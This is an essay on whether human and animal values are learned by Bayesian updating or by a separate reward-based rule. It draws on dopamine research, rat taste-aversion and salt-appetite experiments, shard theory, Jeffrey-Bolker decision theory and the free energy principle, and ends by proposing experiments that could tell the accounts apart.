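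Predictive processing theorists have tried to explain value learning without reward. Colombo and Wright (2016), in *Explanatory pluralism*, describe a proposal in which prior beliefs about how states follow one another replace rewards and costs, and dopamine encodes precision. Rewards are then, in the proposal's words, "just familiar sensory states". Colombo and Wright object that many familiar states aren't rewarding. A packed train is familiar to a commuter, for example, but not rewarding. *100 words on reward prediction error* (2019) presents the predictive view that the brain updates its beliefs and selects a preferred course of action rather than maximising reward. This still doesn't explain what makes a course of action preferred.

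Colombo and Wright call the prediction-error hypothesis arguably a major success of computational neuroscience, but they don't think it explains everything dopamine does. One rival theory ties dopamine to motivation and, less directly, to pleasure. Another, incentive salience, holds that dopamine makes things attractive and attention-grabbing, so that an animal "wants" them whether or not it enjoys them. Each theory explains some evidence that the others explain poorly, and Colombo and Wright conclude that no single theory should absorb the rest. This pluralism counts against predictive processing as a theory of the whole mind. It also means that the success of reward learning in its own area doesn't show that every change in what people want works the same way.

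Later evidence complicates the standard model. The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories* argues that some findings are inconsistent with it and that the field needs testable alternatives. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, accept that the original account is probably too simple, since dopamine also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sights and movements, and influences which action the animal selects. They nevertheless defend a revised version of the prediction-error idea. Other experiments on rats and humans suggest that dopamine carries information about features of a reward unrelated to its value, and the mouse experiments of 2025 found a dopamine signal that trains habits without reward. This last result is also evidence against the strong claim that action always needs a value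 signal.

There is good evidence that brains compute errors about reward, but it is much less clear that people acquire new final values through these errors. The same neurons could instead be part of a system that estimates reward.

### Giving credit to the right thing

Reinforcement learning could work alongside predictive processing rather than replace it. In an earlier paper, *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance*, Colombo (2013) sketches how a Bayesian system and a reward-learning system could together produce behaviour that follows social norms. Someone who moves abroad might infer from watching people that they queue for the bus, and come to care about queuing after getting disapproving looks for not doing it.

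A similar division could run through the whole brain. Prediction errors would train its model of the world, and reward would train how it uses that model. When somebody throws the woman an apple, many small models predict the apple's path and how it will feel in her hand, and her brain revises or discards those that are wrong. If catching the apple pleases her, reward strengthens the plan of reaching out. But the two kinds of training have to stay partly separate, because if reward also strengthened her models of where the apple is, she would come to see it where she wanted it to be.

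Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, develops this combination into an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner worked, says that the theory starts from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. A "shard" is an influence on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular situations. In CHAI's example, a person sees a friend smile, which activates her reward centre. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Eventually she has a friendship shard, which inclines her to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

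Credit assignment means working out how much to update the value of each earlier event. A simple method gives less credit to events further back. If the smile produces an error of 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and credit halves with each step, the joke gains 0.5 and the earlier decision to visit gains 0.25. If she also scratched her nose just before the smile, the scratching gains 0.5 too. It takes many more visits, some with jokes and some with scratching, to separate the values of the two.

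On this theory, her father's smile causes the pianist to value music, but the smile isn't what she values. His approval strengthened the thoughts that led her to play, and because those thoughts were about music, she developed an inclination towards music. The commuter's train had no such effect on him.

But the simple rule also weakens a value when the reward stops. If playing is worth 1 on the day her father dies and gives no reward after that, a learning rate of 0.5 reduces its value to about 0.001 after ten evenings of playing. For the value to last, playing must keep rewarding her in some other way, or something must protect the shard from being unlearned. If someone sold her piano, a shard that acts only when a piano is nearby wouldn't make her look for another. A shard theorist can say that thinking about music is enough to activate the shard, but this requires a planner that can get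 from the thought to a piano shop.

### Goals that only ritual can change

Reward has another weakness as a way to teach values. A child whose parents punish him for lying may come to value honesty, or he may just get better at not being caught. The punishment is equally unpleasant in both cases and doesn't indicate which lesson he should learn.

This worry has led to a different proposal, which still treats goals as beliefs but holds that ritual can change them. Like Klein's argument, it starts from the premise that motivating states must resist contrary evidence. On this proposal, the mind must therefore protect its goals from change, as a computer write-protects a file. People would then learn about means from ordinary talk and experience without changing their goals. Yet children do acquire goals from the people around them.

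The proposed loophole is that people guess their own motives from their actions, much as in the account where people infer their preferences from their behaviour. Most actions have an obvious practical explanation, so they reveal nothing new. Ritual consists of actions that no practical motive explains. Someone who kills a valuable cow and doesn't eat it can't have done it out of hunger, so he finds a motive in the surrounding myths instead. After enough ceremonies, he concludes that he is devoted to the god and acts accordingly.

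Protected goals shouldn't need upkeep. If no information about the world can alter a worshipper's devotion, he has no reason to go back to the temple every week. Yet people do lose their motives, sometimes all at once, as in depression. The best available answer to this objection is that the mind contains many competing agents and only pretends to have a single will, so ceremonies renew the pretence. That may be true, but it implies that goals are merely hard to change. The theory then needs an account of how much contrary experience it takes to change them, which protecting goals was meant to make unnecessary. People also pick up values from praise, shame and stories, and someone could go through life with hardly any ritual and still care about things.

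As a rule of learning, moreover, this one is Bayesian. The worshipper treats his own behaviour as evidence and infers its cause.

### When the taste itself turns bad

Experiments with rats come closer to showing a change in value. American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* describes how the psychologist John Garcia gave rats sweetened water from a tube that flashed and clicked when they licked it, and made them ill with radiation. Later the rats avoided sweet water without the light and noise, but kept drinking plain water with them. Other rats, which got an electric shock instead of radiation, were put off only by the light and noise.

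A single pairing of a taste with sickness can be enough to produce an aversion, which fits the reward rule with a high learning rate. The rule is less able to explain why the aversion is to the taste in particular. Taste, light and noise were all paired with the sickness, so a rule that treats cues equally should have lowered the value of all three. A Bayesian model can explain the difference through its prior. Suppose a rat starts with odds of 9 to 1 that an illness comes from something it tasted rather than something it saw. If the taste and the light always occurred together, the illness doesn't change those odds, and the rat still attributes it mostly to the taste.

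Familiarity matters too, which is a problem for the example of the woman at the tap. It is hard to give rats an aversion to plain water. Experimenters have done it by pairing water with illness several times, by using rats that had never drunk water before, or by giving the rats a second, safe taste first. Results on how familiarity works are mixed, but a fixed learning rate of 0.5 seems too high for a drink an animal has had a thousand times. The Bayesian estimator does better. If 99 good glasses have given its estimate a precision of 99, one bad glass lowers the value only from 1 to 0.98.

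Both results concern how an animal learns what is bad for it, but they leave open whether the taste itself becomes unpleasant or the animal merely expects something bad to follow. To find out, researchers can drip a solution into a rat's mouth and watch its face and paws. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws in response to sweet tastes, and gape and rub their chins in response to bitter ones.

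Pelchat and colleagues found in 1983 that rats made nauseous after drinking sugar water drank less of it and started to gape at the taste. Rats that were shocked after drinking it also drank less, but didn't start to gape. This difference is very close to the distinction between instrumental and final value. The shocked rats seem to have learned that sugar water is dangerous, while the nauseated rats seem to have stopped liking it. Bayesian updating is enough to explain the first change, but the second is the best evidence so far that another process is involved.

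This evidence isn't conclusive. A gaping rat might be reacting to the nausea it expects rather than the taste. Later researchers have also questioned whether nausea is as special as this suggests, since some report changed reactions to tastes after drugs or pain.

The finding doesn't quite support the simple reward rule either. Under that rule, sickness changes the value the animal stores for the drink, but the reward from the next mouthful is taken as given. Here the animal's response to the mouthful itself seems to have changed. If so, the bad experience altered the reward, and the equation has no term for that.

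Something similar happens with pleasant tastes in humans. *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* describes a 1983 experiment in which people drank several flavoured teas, one of them always with sugar. Afterwards they preferred that flavour even without sugar. The student who came to love coffee may have learned to like it in a similar way if she took sugar in it at first. The unsweetened tea ought to have disappointed the tea drinkers if, as a Bayesian could say, they still half expected the sugar.

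### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested what they call the dominant view, that learned desires simply come from past associations with reward. A metal lever slid briefly into the rats' cage before each dose of a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the salt disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. Robinson and Berridge then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives and presented the lever again. The rats immediately jumped on it and gnawed it, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

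The rats stopped avoiding the lever before they had tasted salt while sodium-depleted, which learning from reward doesn't predict. Suppose training had brought the lever's stored value to −1. Sodium depletion isn't a reward that follows the lever, so the value should still have been −1 when the lever came back, and the rats should have avoided it. The value should have risen to 0 only after they tasted salt and found it good, with a reward of 1, and then to 0.5 after a second taste.

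What they had learned was presumably that the lever comes before salt, and their bodies supplied the rest. With invented numbers:

pull of the lever = probability of salt × how good salt is for the body now

Before depletion this might be 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and afterwards 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, with the belief unchanged. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* formalises a similar idea, that the brain recomputes a cue's attraction from the animal's present state. It also cites earlier studies in which experimenters mixed salt with a bitter or sour taste, which served as the cue. Sodium-depleted rats later drank the bitter or sour liquid without the salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the general idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that bodily states change the appeal of learned cues as they change the appeal of food and warmth.

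The rats' behavior is evidence against simple stored values, and stronger evidence against the counting rule. Under that rule, every dose of salt in training would have added to the count for salt, so the rats should have come to prefer it while they still found it disgusting. The experiment supports the Humean picture, in which wanting can change while belief stays the same.

This is weak evidence for a non-Bayesian learning rule, though, because the rats didn't learn their new desire. A predictive theorist can say that they were born with preferences that depend on the state of the body, just as the diner's preference for cake depended on whether it was her birthday. The rats had never had a chance to learn that salt cures a lack of sodium, so that link must be innate on any theory.

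Not every kind of wanting adjusts so quickly. When an animal works for a particular food, for instance by pressing a lever, it may have to taste the food again in its new bodily state before it changes how hard it works. Stored values may model this kind of wanting reasonably well, even if they fail to model how a cue attracts an animal.

### What makes something a reward

In a computer program, the designer decides what counts as a reward. An animal receives no such reward from outside. It only gets sensations, such as the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to assign them a value itself. Haas describes this problem, which the neuroscientists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward.

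*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats became less active than normal when the animals tasted salt in an ordinary state. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this by adding a drive to a reward learner. The drive measures the body's distance from its set point, and in a simple version, the reward is the reduction in that distance. If the set point for sodium is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 3, a rat at 10 ends up 3 away and gets a reward of −3, while a rat at 4 moves from 6 away to 3 away and gets +3.

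A predictive theorist will recognise the set point as a stubborn prior and the reward as a reduction in error. For bodily needs, both theories trace the standard to natural selection, but they differ over what the reduction in error does afterwards. If it directly strengthens the animal's preference for salty food, the learning rule is non-Bayesian, even if all its terms have predictive names.

For values people acquire during their lives, Juechems and Summerfield suggest that humans also have cognitive set points, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward comes from measuring the distance to these goals. This would explain why the pianist still enjoys playing when nobody is listening. If music has become one of her goals, progress at the piano is rewarding whether or not her father approves. A steady reward of 0.6 from playing well would keep the value of playing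 at about 0.6 indefinitely.

But it means that goals define rewards, and we wanted rewards to explain goals. The explanation could still start with something innate, such as liking parents' approval, which children plausibly don't have to learn. Approval made playing music valuable to her, and at some point playing well became a goal that produced its own rewards. The rule explains how approval raised the value of playing and how the later rewards kept that value up. It doesn't explain how something she valued for the sake of approval became a goal, which is when she came to want music for itself.

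## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart

A pianist who turns down a chess course may value music for itself, or she may just believe that chess would bore her. If every choice could be explained in either way, there might be no fact about whether her values or her beliefs had changed, and the dispute over learning rules would be about notation.

A single choice is often not enough to tell a person's beliefs from her values. Suppose a thirsty woman refuses a drink from the tap that is worth 1 to her. She may give illness a probability of 0.5 and count it as a loss of 4, or give it a probability of 0.05 and count it as a loss of 40. The expected loss is 2 either way. Another choice would separate the two cases. If she knew that a different drink, also worth 1, carried a 5 per cent risk of the same illness, she would accept it in the first case, where the expected loss is 0.2, and refuse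 it in the second, where it is still 2. But a theorem in decision theory shows that even a complete list of preferences may not separate beliefs from values.

### One set of preferences, two descriptions

The theorem comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Abram Demski raised it in reply to Kulveit's post to point out that inferring people's values is already hard in ordinary expected utility theory, even without assuming predictive processing.

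Suppose a good outcome and a bad one each have a probability of 0.5, with values of +1 and −1. Multiply each probability by (1 + 0.5 × value), and divide each value by the same factor:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | +1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

In the new description, the agent is more optimistic but dislikes the bad outcome more. Her preferences are the same. She still ranks the good outcome first and the bad one last, and she still assigns a value of 0 to not knowing which will happen.

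The method also works with many outcomes, because it leaves each product of probability and value unchanged. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the sum of these products for the outcomes it allows, divided by the sum of their probabilities. A proposition with an old value of V therefore gets a new value of V / (1 + 0.5V), which rises with V as long as the factor 1 + 0.5V stays positive. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the full range of permitted changes. The 0.5 can be any number that keeps every factor positive, so a single set of preferences usually has infinitely many descriptions. The exception is when an agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, and Broome admits that it isn't clear what is special about such preferences.

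The new description can have strange consequences. Suppose the shop is as likely to be open as shut, and the woman is as likely to walk there as to stay at home, whether or not it is open:

| What happens | Probability | Value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She walks, shop open | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| She walks, shop shut | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.188 | −0.67 |
| She stays, shop open | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.219 | −0.29 |
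| She stays, shop shut | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.219 | −0.29 |

She prefers walking under both descriptions. But under the new one, the probability that the shop is open is 2/3 if she walks and 1/2 if she stays, as if her decision were a clue to the shopkeeper's hours. Demski's post *Probability is real and value is complex* has a similar example, in which choosing a path becomes evidence about where the paths lead. Demski agrees that this is weird but says it follows from the axioms.

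A critic could reasonably say that the woman knows her walk is no evidence about the shop, so the first description is right. Jeffrey's theory can't use this knowledge, because it starts from preferences alone. Predictive processing can, because its probabilities determine the size of prediction errors as well as guiding choice. In the two-outcome example, the bad outcome carries 1 bit of surprise on the first description and 2 bits on the second. If the brain computes such errors, the two descriptions lead to different predictions about it. A predictive theorist therefore can't easily dismiss the distinction between beliefs and values as merely notation.

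Leonard Savage's rival theory fixes the probabilities by using more preferences. To find out whether the woman thinks rain is more likely than not, we can let her choose between getting a bottle of water if it rains tomorrow and getting the same bottle if it doesn't. Broome notes that some of the gambles in Savage's theory are causally impossible, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Demski thinks it is cheating to adopt axioms like Savage's, which rule out the re-description. A comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions another way to fix the probabilities, which is to add the agent's own judgements about which of two things is more likely.

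Bets reveal a person's probabilities only if the prize is worth the same to her whatever the outcome. Suppose she pays £2 for a policy that pays £100 if her tap water is contaminated. She may give contamination a probability of 2 per cent, or she may give it 1 per cent and expect money to be worth twice as much to her when she has to buy all her water. A commenter on Demski's post compares the theorem to a method that traders use, in which probabilities are adjusted to account for people's attitudes to risk.

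A second result, the complete class theorem, seems to make the problem worse. Theorists of active inference often take it to show that any behaviour is what a Bayesian agent would do, given suitable prior beliefs and a suitable measure of loss. A diner who eats only spaghetti may love it, or may think that everything else on the menu is poisonous. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022) say in *Testable or bust* that this reading of the theorem may be wrong. On a more careful reading, the theorem shows that no rival rule does better than a Bayesian decision rule in every case. That is a reason to use a Bayesian rule, but it doesn't follow that every actual decision plausibly came from one.

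### An argument from fixed rankings

Both results concern an agent's preferences at one time. Value learning is a change over time, and beliefs and values may change in different ways, whatever notation is used to describe them.

When an agent learns something for certain, Bayesian updating gives a probability of zero to every outcome ruled out by what she learned, and multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor. It doesn't change the values of the remaining outcomes, except that on Jeffrey's scale they may all shift by the same amount, which keeps their order the same. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't change their order either. So if the agent reverses her ranking of two fully described outcomes that are still possible, she has done something besides Bayesian updating.

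Take these two outcomes:

- She was ill from tap water last month, and today she drinks a harmless glass of it.
- She was ill from tap water last month, and today she stays thirsty for an hour.

Suppose that before the illness she valued the harmless glass at 1 and thirst at 0, and that afterwards she values the glass at −1. Re-describing both stages with the factor above changes the 1 to 0.67 and the −1 to −2, and leaves thirst at 0. The glass still goes from better than thirst to worse, and would do so with any other permitted number in place of the 0.5.

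Richard Bradley makes a closely related distinction in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change*. Becker's thesis is that we can explain behaviour in general by assuming that people have fixed and universal tastes. In Bradley's first model, only the agent's information changes. In the second, her prior beliefs can change too, but her fundamental desires stay fixed. Only the third allows those desires to change. Neither of the first two models could describe the woman if her ranking really reversed.

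Models like the third often describe how to make preferences consistent again after one has changed. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's Bayesian model with one by Sven Ove Hansson. Both revise an agent's other preferences to fit the ones that changed. Grüne-Yanoff objects that the Bayesian model is unrealistic and leaves out an important way in which preferences change. Even if the model were a complete theory of consistency, it would not explain why the first preference changed.

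The weak point in the argument from fixed rankings is the phrase "fully described". Broome gives the example of a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is. Under Bolker's axioms, any description of an outcome, however detailed, can be divided further in this way. A defender of Bayesian updating could therefore say that the woman is still uncertain about something in the "harmless glass", and that her beliefs about it have changed.

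However, the argument doesn't require complete descriptions, only two propositions that each include everything the agent has learned. This is why both outcomes in the example mention the illness. Updating doesn't change the relative probabilities of the possibilities within each proposition, so it can't reverse the order of the two propositions. If she has also learned, for example, that the glass smells of chlorine, both descriptions should include that too.

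Given this repair, a critic has to compare how she ranks the outcomes now with how she would have ranked them before, on the supposition that she had been ill. If she already preferred thirst to a harmless glass on that supposition, the illness only selected a preference she had all along. This is quite plausible for taste and sickness, since evolution could have built in a conditional aversion. It is much less plausible that the pianist was born with a preference for music conditional on having a particular father and practising for twenty years.

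The defender's other option is to include facts about value in the outcomes. Suppose drinking the water is worth 1 if it is good for her to drink it and −1 if it is bad, and staying thirsty is worth 0. When her confidence that drinking is good for her falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the expected value of drinking falls from 0.8 to −0.6. Updating alone has reversed her preference between drinking and staying thirsty, while her ranking of the three outcomes is unchanged.

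This account treats values as a hidden quantity, much as the counting rule of Sajid and colleagues does. The response is legitimate, but it makes a further claim about the agent. If "good" refers to a lasting fact about her, she should now think she was wrong to enjoy the water before. If it refers to how the water suits her at the time, the updating only follows a change that something else caused, as with the student's taste for coffee.

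The argument therefore works against theories whose outcomes are ordinary events, such as drinking and falling ill, if the agent's earlier preferences didn't already provide for the change. It doesn't show that the change came from learning, because injury or aging could also reverse a ranking.

### Two readings of the free energy principle

Some theorists would appeal to the free energy principle to reject a separate rule for values. Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle, one as a claim about the mechanism inside a living thing and the other as only a description that fits the living thing. Whether the appeal works depends on which reading is right.

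On the first reading, if all learning happens through that mechanism, and the mechanism approximates Bayesian inference, then no learning rule lets reward directly change a preference. This is a substantial claim about brains, and good evidence for such a rule would count against it.

Junker and colleagues point out that, on the second reading, the mechanism could be completely different in a rock, an oil drop and a person. Suppose the woman follows the simple reward rule. She learns to avoid bad water, stays healthy, and so behaves as if she expected to be healthy. The principle and the reward rule are both true of her, so on this reading the principle can't be a reason to accept or reject a non-Bayesian rule.

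Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) use the language of the second reading in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*. They write that a system that keeps itself in its characteristic states "can be described as if" it were inferring the causes of its observations, and they call this a "somewhat tautological description". They also mention open systems for which nobody has established such a description. Yet they argue that learning from value is less efficient than their own approach, and a principle that describes both methods of learning equally well can't support that comparison.

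Their own method also lets how good an outcome is affect what the agent learns, which is the mark of a non-Bayesian rule. Their agent learns to play a small arcade game by building a model from scratch, keeping transitions that form closed routes through rewarding states and removing those that lead to penalised states. The authors see this as selecting a model that minimises expected free energy. The method doesn't show how an agent gets new final values, because the rewards and penalties are given and the agent learns only how to reach or avoid them.

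Junker and colleagues add that models which score plans by expected free energy don't depend on the principle. So a theorist could keep these models, give up the principle as a claim about mechanisms, and use reward to train the preferences.

### Whether the framework can be tested

Miłkowski and Litwin ask whether predictive processing itself, rather than the free energy principle, is testable. They say a theory can go wrong by failing to predict something that happens, or by allowing models of things that can't happen. They think the second problem is more serious for predictive processing, because a theory that can accommodate any result gives no information about which result to expect.

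One example is the female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. She probably doesn't need a predictive model to do this, so she looks like a counterexample to the claim that all cognition involves one. But a defender of the claim could relabel the signal from her ears as errors about where the male is, and the signals coming back as predictions, without changing anything in the account of her wiring or behaviour.

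They make a similar complaint about vision. Some theorists say that the brain has separate pathways for what an object is and where it is because the two are statistically independent. In 2021, Pitcher and Ungerleider described a third pathway, for perceiving other people's movements and expressions. The theory hadn't specified how many pathways to expect, although it's easy to call this another independent factor afterwards.

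Miłkowski and Litwin accept that more specific versions of predictive processing have testable content. A hierarchical version, for example, requires separate units for predictions and errors at each level of the brain. They conclude that predictive processing is currently a framework for building models and has not yet earned the status of a unifying theory. Seth and colleagues say much the same of the free energy principle, but the two sides disagree about how much a growing collection of models supports the framework.

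The same complaint applies to reward learning if researchers can choose the rewards after seeing the behaviour, which was Chomsky's objection to Skinner. A fair test has to fix the priors, likelihoods and rewards in advance. It also has to fix the list of outcomes, because researchers could otherwise rescue almost any Bayesian account by adding facts about value afterwards.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

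Speed of learning is the easiest thing to measure, but it isn't enough to decide between the accounts, since a Bayesian with a weak prior can also learn from a single bite. The accounts differ more over how speed should change with experience. If a drink's quality is constant, each further glass should move a Bayesian estimate by a smaller share of the error, whereas under a reward rule with a fixed learning rate the share stays the same. A Bayesian who thinks the quality may have changed will also learn quickly, so experimenters would need to control how much the quality changes and ask people how much they think it does.

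A better test would hold the information constant and vary how good the outcome is. Suppose people try two unfamiliar drinks that are equally surprising and equally reliable, one delicious and the other disgusting. If the disgusting one changes their preferences much faster, without a matching difference in how fast their forecasts change, then the drink's taste seems to affect the speed of learning. A Bayesian could explain this with a prior that bad tastes are more reliable signs of danger, but would have to state that prior before the experiment and show that it predicts other results.

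If beliefs and values are distinct, it should also be possible to change what people expect without changing what they like, and vice versa. This should be very hard if preferences are just forecasts, or if both follow the same counts. Experimenters could teach people that a drink will be served every day without making it any more pleasant, or change how much people like it while serving it just as often. They would need to measure forecasts separately from choices, for example with bets whose prizes have nothing to do with the drink. The rats that suddenly wanted salt already show that wanting can change without a matching change in expectation, but that change wasn't learned.

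To test whether a final value has changed, experimenters would have to ask people how they would rank two outcomes if they had been through a certain experience, then give them the experience and ask again. A reversal would be evidence against simple updating. But people are often bad at predicting their own tastes, so a Bayesian could say that their first answers misreported preferences they already had. Choices made before the experience, with something at stake, would be better evidence than stated rankings.

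Distinct neural signals would help tell beliefs and values apart if each had its own effect on learning. If blocking one signal stopped an animal from learning which events follow which, but not from changing its likes and dislikes, and blocking another did the reverse, that would be strong evidence for two systems. It wouldn't show that the system for likes and dislikes was non-Bayesian, because that system might only be estimating reward.

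Experimenters could trigger an animal's reward signal artificially to test whether the animal treats the signal as evidence or the signal changes its preferences directly. An animal that treats the signal as evidence should learn to discount it if a light always comes on when the signal is false, just as a woman who knows she is squeamish discounts her disgust at a new cheese. If the animal's preference still grew with every false signal, even though it clearly understood what the light meant, the signal would be changing the preference directly.
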